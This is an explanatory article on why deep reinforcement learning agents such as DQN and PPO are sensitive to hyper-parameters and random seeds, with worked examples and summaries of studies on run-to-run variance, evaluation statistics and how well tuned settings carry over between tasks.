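# Why deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and needs millions of trials

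## How does a deep reinforcement learning agent learn, and what must be set beforehand?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts, its surroundings (the environment) respond, and from time to time the agent receives a number that measures how well it is doing, but it is never given the right answers. Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network, a formula with many adjustable parameters, inside the agent so that it can work from raw input such as a video image. The field grew quickly after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such agents to play seven Atari 2600 games from the pixels and beat an expert human player on three of them, as reported in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. These methods also have a reputation for being slow and unpredictable. The same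 program can succeed or fail depending on numbers chosen before training, and it often needs millions of decisions to learn what a person picks up in a few hours.

### States, rewards and returns

In Breakout, one of the seven games, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores whenever a brick breaks. The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to decide. A single image does not show which way the ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues represented the state with the last four images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The *actions* are the moves the game allows. Breakout has four (do nothing, launch the ball, move left, move right), and other games have as many as 18. The *reward* is the change in the game score after an action. An *episode* or trial is one game from start to finish. The *policy* is the rule by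 which the agent picks its actions.

An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, but the agent usually chooses an action only every fourth frame and repeats it in between. Each choice and the environment's response to it make up one *environment step*, so a second of play is 15 steps.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

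return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a brick that breaks 100 steps later (under seven seconds of play) counts 37% as much as one that breaks immediately. With γ at 0.9, it counts for almost nothing. So the first number someone has to choose, γ, changes what the agent is trained to maximize.

### One update in a table

The *value function* V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then carries on. For the best possible policy, the Q-function obeys the Bellman equation:

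Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and E is the average over the environment's randomness. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

At the start the agent knows none of these values. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, fills a table with guesses, one for each pair of state and action, and corrects an entry each time the agent makes that move:

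Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α, also called the learning rate, sets how much of the error to correct at once. Suppose the table holds 2 for "move left" in some position. The agent moves left, earns a reward of 1, and arrives in a position whose best entry is 4. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the error is 2.6. A step size of 0.5 corrects half of that error, which raises the entry from 2 to 3.3.

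The 4 in that sum is itself an estimate. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the agent learn before the game is over, which is a large practical advantage, but it also passes errors from one estimate to another. If the next position was really worth nothing, the target should have been 1, and the update moved the entry in the wrong direction.

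### From the table to a network

A table is not feasible for Breakout. Four images of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 numbers, and with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. Most of those inputs never occur in the game, but that hardly helps, because a table has a separate entry for each input, so nothing the agent learns about one screen carries over to another that differs by a single pixel.

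A *function approximator*, a formula with adjustable parameters, replaces the table. The 2013 network received the four images and produced one Q-value for each action. It had roughly 680,000 parameters for a game with four actions. Similar screens get similar values, so the network does not have to learn each screen's value separately. However, changing the parameters to correct the value of one screen also shifts the values of others, including those that serve as targets.

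This resembles supervised learning, the ordinary way to train a network to label photographs, in that there is an input, a target, and an error to reduce. Mnih and colleagues pointed out three differences. First, a photograph's label is fixed, but the agent computes its targets from the parameters it is training, so the targets change as it learns. Second, the training data depend on the agent's actions. If its preferred action is to move left, most of its training samples come from the left-hand side of the screen, and if it switches to moving right, most come from the right. Third, the feedback is a single delayed number. A ball drops out of play many steps after the stroke that caused the loss, and losing the game does not identify that stroke. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, suspect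 that the changing targets and data are a large part of why settings that suit one training regime work less well in another.

### Where the settings sit in DQN

A *hyper-parameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training, rather than one the agent learns during training. Two algorithms show where hyper-parameters are used: DQN (deep Q-network), which is Q-learning with a network, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains the policy directly. Both are old by the standards of the field, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still lists them among the major families of methods.

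At each step, DQN takes a random action with some probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists typical settings, in which this probability falls from 100% to 10% over the first million steps. The agent then stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer*, which holds the latest million transitions, or about 18.5 hours of play. Every fourth step, it draws 32 transitions at random, computes a target for each from the Bellman equation, and adjusts the network by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.00025, to bring its Q-values closer to the targets.

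Drawing at random from a long memory breaks up the runs of nearly identical consecutive screens. It also lets the agent reuse its experience. The agent draws 32 transitions every four steps, so it uses each one eight times on average. The number of learning updates per environment step is the *replay ratio*, here one quarter. Most of the stored data come from older versions of the agent, which played differently, so the agent is learning about one policy from data that other policies gathered. This is called *off-policy* learning.

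The 2015 version of DQN computes the targets with a second copy of the network, the *target network*. It updates this copy only every 10,000 steps, so the targets stay fixed between updates.

*Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) describes a DQN agent for the game's first level and gives examples of what goes wrong when these numbers are off. With a buffer of 10,000 transitions, records of Mario's deaths crowded out the successes. A learning rate of 0.001 made the updates unstable, and a target network refreshed every 100 updates changed too fast for the main network to follow. The final settings were a buffer of 50,000 transitions, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a refresh every 500 updates. These diagnoses came from tuning on one version of the level, so they illustrate the mechanisms but are weak evidence for them. DQN is also sensitive to how much it explores. According to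 Google's notes on Dopamine, its software for running such agents, DQN does much better with 1% random actions than with the original 10%.

### Where they sit in PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trained an agent without a replay buffer. The agent produces a probability for each action and also learns a value function as a baseline for judging those actions. On Atari, it played eight copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps each, which gives 1,024 steps of fresh data. For each step, the algorithm estimates the *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the chosen action is than what the policy achieves on average from that state. A setting called λ, here 0.95, determines how much the estimate relies on the rewards that followed and how much on the learned value function.

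The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It goes over the data three times in batches of 256, for a total of twelve gradient steps. Afterwards, the agent discards the data and plays again. Learning from data that the current policy gathered is called *on-policy*, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks PPO among the most popular on-policy algorithms.

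Repeated passes over the same data can push the policy too far, and the clipped update exists to prevent this. Write ρ for the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A for the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ within the stated range. Take ε = 0.2 and a good action that the old policy chose a quarter of the time. Raising its probability to 0.30 improves the objective, and raising it further gains nothing. For a bad action the gain stops at 0.20. The minimum is there so that the full penalty still applies when an update has moved a probability the wrong way.

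Schulman's team tested several clip ranges on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. A range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average fell to −0.39, though it was negative only because of one task, a running half-cheetah. Each setting was run only three times per task, which is weak evidence for ranking the three ranges, but the much larger drop without any limit is much less likely to be due to chance.

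### Sorting and counting the settings

The table sorts the settings by what they control and gives usual values for Atari. The DQN values come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* and Obando-Ceron and colleagues, and the PPO values come from Schulman and colleagues.

| What it governs | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Learning rate 0.00025; batch of 32; target network refreshed every 10,000 steps | Learning rate 0.00025, falling to 0; batch of 256; clip range 0.1, falling to 0 |
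| Return | γ = 0.99; rewards cut to between −1 and 1; one real reward before the bootstrapped guess | γ = 0.99; λ = 0.95 |
| Data use | Buffer of 1 million transitions; one update per 4 steps | 8 parallel games of 128 steps; 3 passes over the data |
| Exploration | Random actions, from 100% down to 10% | A bonus of weight 0.01 for keeping the policy varied |
| Network | Three convolutional layers, then two dense ones | The network of an earlier agent, A3C |

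These groups of settings overlap. For example, the batch size affects both the optimisation and how often the agent reuses its data. The notation is also confusing, because papers use ε for the share of random actions, for PPO's clip range, and for a small constant in Adam, a common optimiser.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted the settings of well-known algorithms. Q-learning with a table has 3: the step size, the discount factor and the share of random actions. DQN has 16 and PPO has 24. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines DQN with six later improvements, has 25, and DreamerV3, a 2023 agent that learns a model of its environment, has 41. Some of these numbers depend on what is treated as a separate setting, since they come partly from published tables and partly from the documentation of popular software.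 The counts also leave out everything in the last row of the table above, so the real totals are higher.

Even DQN's 16 settings are too many to search exhaustively. Three candidate values for each would give 43 million combinations, and each combination would need at least one complete training run. Researchers therefore use default values and informally hand-tune a few settings, such as the learning rate, as Adkins and colleagues observe.

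### Frames, steps and scores

Papers measure experience in different units, and the differences are large enough to invalidate comparisons. The classic Atari benchmark allows 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. At four frames a step, that is 50 million steps, which *Dopamine* (2018), the paper behind Google's software, divides into 200 rounds of 250,000. The Atari 100k benchmark, which tests how much an agent can learn from little experience on 26 of the games, counts in steps. Its 100 thousand steps equal 400 thousand frames, or just under two hours of play. Obando-Ceron and colleagues criticize the inconsistent units in a footnote, but they also give 200 million frames as 500 thousand agent actions, which is a hundred times too few.

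A step is conventionally four frames, but not every paper follows this. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) uses five, so its 50 million frames are 10 million steps and, at one update every four steps, 2.5 million updates. Settings can also be reported in different units. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) refreshes the target network every 10,000 parameter updates. That looks like the usual figure, but updates come once every four steps, so the interval is 40,000 steps.

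Scores need a common scale too, because a good result is a few dozen points in one game and tens of thousands in another. The *human-normalised score* is

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that random play gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1. In Breakout, Mnih and colleagues recorded an average of 168 for DQN, 31 for their human expert and 1.2 for random play, which works out at 5.6. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the same method reached only 0.06. Researchers usually compute this from the raw game score, with no discounting and no clipped rewards, so the agent trains on one quantity and they grade it on another.

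Averaging such numbers can be misleading. Over the seven games of 2013, the mean is 1.43, well above the human level, although DQN lost to the human on four of them. The median is 0.53, and it would stay the same if the three worst results dropped to zero. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed the *interquartile mean* (IQM) instead. The IQM pools the scores from all games and all runs, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. A run is one complete training of an agent. With 26 games and ten runs of each, 130 of the 260 scores count.

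The IQM is still the usual summary on Atari 100k. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because a few easy games, such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull, inflate the mean. But the IQM drops the lowest quarter of results as well as the highest, so an agent can reach an IQM of 1 while a quarter of its results are no better than random play.

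## How far do results move when only the random seed or a setting changes?

Two runs of the same program on the same task rarely end with the same score. The *seed*, a number chosen before a run, determines the network's starting parameters, the agent's random actions, the transitions it draws from its replay buffer and often each episode's starting position. None of these reflects how good the algorithm is. But an agent gathers its own training data, so early luck changes the data it collects next, and two runs that started almost alike can end with very different scores.

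### A hundred runs of the same agent

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much results differ when only the seed changes. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, running each algorithm 100 times per task, for a total of 11,800 runs. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an off-policy algorithm for tasks in which the actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint. The tasks range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. Eleven come from the MuJoCo collection and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million.

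A run's score in this study is the average return over all its episodes, so an agent that learns late scores lower than one that learns early, even if they end up equally good. To measure the spread of the 100 scores on a task, Tanaka and Mahmood take the gap between the 5th and the 95th percentile and rescale it:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest score − lowest score)

They call this the min-max IPR-90. With 100 runs, it is roughly the gap between the fifth-worst and fifth-best run, as a percentage of the task's whole range. On the Control Suite, that range is 0 to 1,000 by design, so 5th and 95th percentiles of 200 and 900 would give a spread of 70%. PPO's returns had about that spread on a task in which a two-legged walker only has to stand up. The MuJoCo tasks have no such limits, so the range there runs from the lowest to the highest return in any of the experiments.

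Tanaka and Mahmood also ran four other algorithms 100 times per task. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 are model-based, meaning they learn to predict how the environment will respond and use the predictions to plan. DQN and Rainbow played five Atari games. Scores in the table are percentages of each task's range, averaged over tasks.

| Algorithm | Steps per run | Median run | Spread, whole run | Spread, end of run |
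|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 | 29.3 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| DQN (Atari) | 50 million | 23.2 | 17.4 | 23.6 |
| Rainbow (Atari) | 50 million | 56.7 | 14.3 | 20.8 |

The last column covers only the final 100,000 steps, or the final 500,000 on Atari. The spread grows there for PPO, SAC and both Atari agents, although it should shrink by then if it came only from some runs learning later than others.

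For the first four algorithms, the medians cover all 48 Control Suite tasks but the spreads cover only 21. Tanaka and Mahmood left a task out of the spreads if at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run stayed below a score of 200, because an agent that fails on every run also has a narrow spread. TD-MPC has the narrowest spread in the table, but its 95th-percentile run stayed below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks.

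A ranking can hold even when results vary widely. Rainbow varies about as much as DQN, but its 5th-percentile runs average 49% of the range, well above the 28% that DQN's 95th-percentile runs average. PPO and SAC are much closer together, so chance has more effect on which one scores higher.

Some of the spread is avoidable. When Tanaka and Mahmood rescaled the signals inside PPO's networks, a technique called normalisation, its runs generally moved closer together or their median rose. The same change left SAC's spread as it was or made it wider. They kept the default settings throughout, including in the main experiment, where one set of values served all 59 tasks. Settings chosen for each task might have narrowed the spread, and the study does not show how much of it came from using the defaults.

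### What a confidence interval leaves out

Most papers report a mean or an interquartile mean (IQM) with a confidence interval. The interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average and shrinks as they add runs, so it doesn't measure how much the runs differ.

The difference would be harmless if scores followed a bell curve, since readers could then calculate the spread from the interval and the number of runs. Tanaka and Mahmood tested the PPO and SAC scores on each task and found that only about 32% of the distributions were compatible with a bell curve. Some of the others had a long tail on one side, and some had two humps, one for the runs that learned the task and one for those that never did. The clearest case is pendulum swing-up, where about 30% of the PPO runs failed to swing a hanging pendulum upright.

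Suppose, with rounder numbers than the real ones, that 30 of 100 runs score 0 and the other 70 score 800. The mean is 560, and its 95% confidence interval is about 488 to 632. No run scored within that interval. The standard deviation is 367, so a chart of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation would cover 193 to 927, which misses every failed run and extends beyond the best ones. With 10,000 runs, the confidence interval would narrow to between 553 and 567, but three runs in ten would still fail. The percentile measure gives a spread of 80% for both 100 and 10,000 runs.

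The percentiles miss failures that occur in fewer than 5% of runs. They also require many runs, because with only five, the 5th percentile is little more than the worst run.

For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained three supervised networks 100 times each: a small one for recognizing handwritten digits, a larger one for classifying photographs, and one for detecting objects in images. The spread was at most 5%, and no run collapsed. PPO's average spread is about six times that maximum, though the comparison is rough because a percentage of a classifier's accuracy differs from a percentage of an agent's return. Tanaka and Mahmood consider 5% a reasonable target for reinforcement learning, and none of the six algorithms in the table has an average spread that low.

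### How few runs can reverse a ranking

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, ten times on the half-cheetah task with identical settings and different seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. Still, every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, and so had their own. Some authors had also run more seeds and reported only the best few.

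Agarwal and colleagues, who proposed the IQM, estimated how often such accidents would mislead researchers. They trained five agents on the 26 games of Atari 100k, 100 times each, then drew small random samples from those runs to imitate published experiments. Earlier papers had compared two of the agents, versions of Rainbow called DER and OTR, on five runs each, and OTR had come out ahead. The larger set of runs suggests that DER may be better.

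At the time, practitioners usually summarized results on this benchmark by the median over games and commonly believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough. Agarwal's team concluded that 50 to 100 were needed. They also compared two separate sets of 100 runs of the same agent, SPR, and found that the medians could still differ by 20%. They needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a real improvement of 25%, and about 100 to detect one of 10%.

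Another problem with the median is that its expected value changes with the number of runs. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 on the human-normalised scale between five runs and 100 runs, while SPR's advantage over one of its rivals was only 0.08.

Few laboratories have the computing power for 100 runs per game. On the full-length Atari benchmark, five runs of each of 50-odd games already take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, so 100 would take over 50 years. Agarwal's team therefore looked for ways to learn more from a few runs. One is to report the IQM, which varies less than the median. They also recommend reporting an interval that uses all the games together. To compute it, one draws runs at random for each game, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the IQM. This is done thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. On Atari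 100k, this works well with ten runs per game, but with three the interval is too narrow.

Fixing the seed in advance, as some researchers have proposed, lets others repeat a run but does not show how the algorithm would perform with other seeds. The chosen seeds may also happen to suit one algorithm better than another. Even with the same seed, a repeated run may not match exactly, because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly.

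Agarwal's team reexamined published comparisons on other benchmarks and calculated the chance that one run of the newer algorithm, claimed to be better, beats one run of the older one on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the chance was only 50% to 70% for several claimed improvements, and between 40% and 50% for one pair of algorithms. A 60% chance is consistent with a small but real improvement, but anyone who trains the new algorithm once still has a good chance of doing worse than with the old one.

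At least one of the reversals came from the scoring method rather than luck, so more seeds would not have removed the error. The published result for CURL, another of the five agents on Atari 100k, used the maximum score across evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When DER was scored the same way, its scores rose far above those published for CURL, although CURL had seemed to be the better agent.

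### When a setting changes

Henderson's team also held the seeds fixed and changed one setting at a time, with five runs for each variant. PPO's default policy network had two layers of 64 units. With layers of 400 and 300 units, a size that other papers had used, its average return fell from 2,790 to 61 on a hopping robot and from 2,201 to −1,180 on the half-cheetah. Enlarging the value network instead had almost no effect on the hopping robot's return but reduced the half-cheetah's by about a third.

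These differences are too large for seed noise to explain. A footnote in the paper gives a likely reason for the collapse. With the larger network, each update changed the policy about 33 times as much, by a standard measure of the distance between two policies. A lower learning rate or a tighter clip range might have prevented the collapse, so the result is good evidence that how well a setting works depends on the other settings, and only weak evidence against large networks.

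Two implementations of the same algorithm can give different results even when all the listed settings are equal. Henderson's team ran three public implementations of TRPO on the half-cheetah with the same network and hyper-parameters, and the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. The programs differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the method for fitting the value function, and each of these is in effect another setting.

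People choose settings by comparing scores, so seed noise also affects tuning. In Tanaka and Mahmood's data, PPO's scores on a task have a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 0–100 scale. A rough calculation, which optimistically assumes bell-shaped scores, shows how often this noise would hide a true difference of 5 points between two settings. The worse setting would score higher about 37% of the time with one run each, 24% with five runs each, and 8% with 20 runs each. A search over dozens of settings with one run each will therefore often pick a setting that scored well by luck over one that is truly better.

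### What tuning for each task is worth

A single bad result like the collapsed hopper does not tell us how sensitive an algorithm is in general. Adkins and colleagues, whose counts of hyper-parameters appeared earlier, proposed a measure that compares two ways of using an algorithm. Someone can tune it separately for every task, or find the one setting that does best on average and use it everywhere. The difference between the two scores is the sensitivity:

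sensitivity = average over tasks of the best score on each task − best average score of any single setting

Before averaging, they rescale each task's scores so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all the scores they observed on that task and 1 is the 95th.

Take two tasks and two settings:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Setting B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
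| Best on each task | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 |

Tuning for each task selects A on the first and B on the second, for an average of 0.875. The best single setting is B, which averages 0.75. The sensitivity is 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125. If B had also been best on the first task, the sensitivity would be zero.

Adding a setting C that scores 0.05 on both tasks would not change this sum, nor would adding fifty such settings. The measure captures how much one gains by tuning again for each new task, but not the risk of picking a bad setting.

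To apply it, Adkins's team tested five values for each of four PPO settings, or 625 combinations: the learning rate of the policy network, the learning rate of the value network, the weight λ in the advantage estimate, and the weight of the bonus for keeping the policy varied. They ran every combination 200 times on each of five tasks with simulated bodies, including an ant, a hopper and a swimmer, for 3 million steps per run. They then repeated this for six modified versions of PPO, for a total of over 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion environment steps. They needed this many runs because the formula uses maximum scores, and the highest of 625 noisy averages is likely to be partly luck.

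All six modifications were normalisations, which rescale a quantity in the algorithm so that it varies less in size from task to task. Many researchers expect this to make tuning easier. If rewards on one task are a hundred times larger than on another, dividing each task's rewards by their typical size should let the same learning rate work on both. Three of the modifications rescaled the advantages, two rescaled the agent's observations, and one compressed the targets of the value function.

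None of the six methods raised the tuned score while also lowering the sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling the advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. Compressing the value targets lowered the score. Rescaling the observations may have reduced the sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

The best single setting's score is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it falls when a modification raises the sensitivity more than the tuned score. For example, if the tuned score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and the sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.18, the best single setting's score falls from 0.70 to 0.67. Such a modification helps people who tune for each task but hurts those who rely on one setting. Two of the three ways of rescaling the advantages, both taken from the agent DreamerV3, followed this pattern. The third, which subtracts the batch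 mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, raised the tuned score more than the sensitivity, so the best single setting's score also rose.

This is compatible with the benefit that Tanaka and Mahmood found for PPO. They normalised the signals within the network and measured the spread between seeds, whereas Adkins's team normalised the algorithm's inputs, advantages and targets and measured the spread between settings. A change to an algorithm can narrow one spread and widen the other.

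The five tasks needed different settings even though they are fairly similar. For example, one combination was near the top on the half-cheetah but did poorly on the swimmer. When the researchers dropped each task in turn, the positions of the variants relative to plain PPO stayed mostly the same. A more varied set of tasks could still change the results, particularly for the compressed value targets, which should help most when rewards differ greatly in size. The researchers also excluded combinations that broke down numerically in more than 10% of runs and, for the rest, averaged only the runs that survived, so a setting that failed in one run out of twelve was not penalized for those failures.

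Two algorithms can be equally sensitive but take very different amounts of work to tune, if one has a single delicate setting and the other has a dozen. Adkins's team added a second measure, the *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, to capture this difference. It is the smallest number of settings that must be changed from task to task, starting from the best single set of values, to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some versions of PPO got nearly all the benefit from tuning three of the four settings, while others kept improving with every setting tuned. One of the DreamerV3 methods for rescaling the advantages also raised the number of settings that needed tuning. The next section covers which settings matter most and whether good values carry over to other tasks.

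### How wide is the region of good settings?

The sensitivity formula ignores the risk of picking a bad setting to begin with. That risk depends on how many settings work at all, which Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured in *When Are RL Hyperparameters Benign?* for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. When an agent that gathers its own data does badly with some setting, the setting may have harmed the learning itself or led the agent to collect poor data, and it is hard to tell which. A fixed dataset rules out the second cause. The agents in this study had to reach whatever goal state the researchers specified.

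The paper's conclusions have changed since it first came out. The February 2026 version compared two methods, HIQL and QRL, mainly on mazes. HIQL learns a value function by bootstrapping. QRL does not bootstrap, and instead learns a distance between states by pushing states apart in general while keeping consecutive ones about one step from each other. In the last phase of training, with data that improved from phase to phase, 80% of the settings for QRL reached at least 80% of the best score, against 52% for HIQL. With data of constant quality, the shares were 66% and 42%. The researchers also found that updates for different goals pulled the value network's parameters in opposite directions more often in HIQL. They concluded that sensitivity to settings is not inevitable in reinforcement learning and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

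Two methods are limited evidence for that conclusion. HIQL and QRL differ in their objectives and update rules as well as in bootstrapping, and the researchers acknowledged that comparing them could not establish a cause. Some of their results also conflict with the conclusion. When the data improved over time, choosing a setting after the first of four phases lowered HIQL's score in the later phases by an average of 25% of the attainable score, and QRL's by 42%. QRL was the safer of the two only from the second phase on.

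The current version, which has a new title, uses a better-controlled comparison of four methods, two with bootstrapping and two without. All four now turn their value estimates into a policy by imitating the actions in the dataset, with more weight on those with a high estimated advantage. The researchers drew 64 combinations of the learning rate and a temperature that controls how strongly the advantages affect the imitation. They trained with each combination using five seeds on two mazes and two tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

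On one of the mazes, 66% of the settings for one method and 59% for another came within 90% of that method's best score. For each of the other two methods, only 3% did, or about two settings out of 64. On the manipulation tasks, those other two methods had the larger shares.

The reversal is hard to reconcile with the February conclusion. Whether a method bootstraps does not change from task to task, so if bootstrapping alone made settings hard to choose, the same methods should have had the narrow regions on every task. Bootstrapping may still contribute in combination with a particular kind of task or data, and a later section explains how it can go wrong, but the main text of the current version no longer attributes the sensitivity to it. The 3% figures are also evidence against another February claim, that a wide range of settings generally works once the data are fixed. These agents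 gathered no data, yet two of the four methods still had very narrow regions on that maze.

These percentages depend on the range of the search. Töpperwien's team drew learning rates from one millionth to one hundredth, a factor of 10,000, and anyone who started near the usual value of 0.0003 would have better odds than 3%. The percentages are also relative to each method's own best score, so a method that never does very well can still have a wide range of settings that score close to its best.

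## Which settings matter most, and do good ones carry over to other tasks?

Rainbow's developers chose its settings for the full Atari benchmark, with 50 million steps per game. In 2019, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the next screen and trains its policy on the predictions. SimPLe beat Rainbow with about 100 thousand steps per game, which seemed to favor learning a model of the game. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) responded in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* by adjusting Rainbow to the smaller budget. Their Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) matched SimPLe's median score after 70 thousand steps and was about 25% ahead at 100 thousand.

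Rainbow's original settings allow little learning in so short a run. The agent stores 20,000 steps before it starts to learn and then makes one update every four steps, so 100,000 steps yield only 20,000 updates. DER starts after 1,600 steps and updates at every step, which gives about 98,000. Both refresh the target network every 2,000 updates, so Rainbow gets 10 refreshes and DER gets 49. To estimate a position's value, the agent counts the real rewards over the next few steps (3 in Rainbow, 20 in DER) and adds a bootstrapped guess for the rest. Each refresh lets information about a reward reach positions that many steps further back. By this rough count, which ignores what the network generalizes from one screen to another, a reward affects the values of positions about 30 steps earlier in Rainbow (two seconds of play) and nearly 1,000 steps earlier in DER.

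The more frequent updates helped most. Going back to one update every four steps hurt DER's performance more than cutting the number of real rewards from 20 to 5. Quadrupling the batch size, so that fewer updates drew the same total number of transitions from the buffer, did not make up for the drop.

The usual account that retuning alone reversed the result is nearly right, but DER also has a smaller network, with two convolutional layers instead of three and half as many units in the dense layer. The published ablations do not test that change separately. The 25% lead also rests on only five runs per game, whereas Agarwal's team needed about 25 runs to detect a difference of that size reliably. The new settings did not suit every game. By the scores in the paper, DER won 16 of the 26 games (the text says 17), and on Breakout it scored 1.9, compared with 12.7 for SimPLe and 1.7 for random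 play.

### A score for consistency

Obando-Ceron and colleagues took DER as their starting point and asked how often good settings stop being good when something else changes. They considered a change of agent, of game and of data budget. For each setting, they rank the candidate values by the agent's final performance and check whether the ranking survives the change. Their Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score is

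THC = average over values of (worst rank − best rank) / (number of values − 1)

Take a setting with three values and three games:

| Value | Rank in game 1 | Rank in game 2 | Rank in game 3 | Range | Range ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The score is 2/3, or about 0.67. A score of 0 means that the order of the values never changes, and a score of 1 means that every value comes first somewhere and last somewhere else. Values with overlapping error bars share an averaged rank, so a setting that makes no measurable difference also scores 0. A setting that scores 0 for either reason does not need to be retuned.

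The experiment tested two agents, DER and DrQ(ε), on the 26 games of Atari 100k. DrQ(ε) is a version of DQN adapted to the small budget. The researchers trained both agents at two lengths, 100,000 steps and 10 million steps (40 million frames), with five seeds per variant and about 108,000 runs in total. They report 12 hyper-parameters, although their list of tested values has 21 entries.

### What had to change

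Settings carried over best between the two agents, which both use Q-learning. At the larger budget, batch size and the number of real rewards before the bootstrapped guess were the least consistent. All the scores were below 0.5, but that is a lenient threshold, because a setting with five clearly separated values would score 0.4 on average even if the two agents' rankings were unrelated.

A larger data budget often called for different values, even with the same agent and games:

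| Setting | 100 thousand steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's ε | Best below 0.00015 | Best at about 0.015 |
| Steps between updates | Best at 1 | Better with less frequent updates |
| Real rewards before the guess | Best at about 10 | Best at lower values, 1 for DER |
| Width of convolutional layers | A quarter of the usual width is worst | A quarter of the usual width is best |
| Normalisation in dense layers | None beats layer normalisation | Layer normalisation is best |

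The settings in the first two rows were the most critical to retune. Adam's ε is a surprising one, because few people tune it. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. At 0.015, ε is large enough to make Adam behave more like ordinary gradient descent.

THC scores were higher across games than across agents or budgets. This is partly because the formula uses the range between best and worst rank, which can only grow as more cases are added, and there were 26 games but only two agents and two budgets. Reversals in individual games are better evidence. For DrQ(ε) at the larger budget, a batch of 4 was the best choice in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest but the worst in nearly all the other games. For DER, a discount factor of 0.99 was best in 12 games but worst in Private Eye.

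Gopher is an extreme case, which Obando-Ceron's team picked because it was unusual. Reducing the number of real rewards from 10 to 1 raised DER's return there about 28-fold, and lowering the discount factor to 0.9 raised it 4.5-fold. DER's defaults are a weak baseline at 10 million steps because they come from the 100-thousand-step benchmark. Still, researchers who follow the common practice of tuning on three to five games before running the whole suite would miss gains like these.

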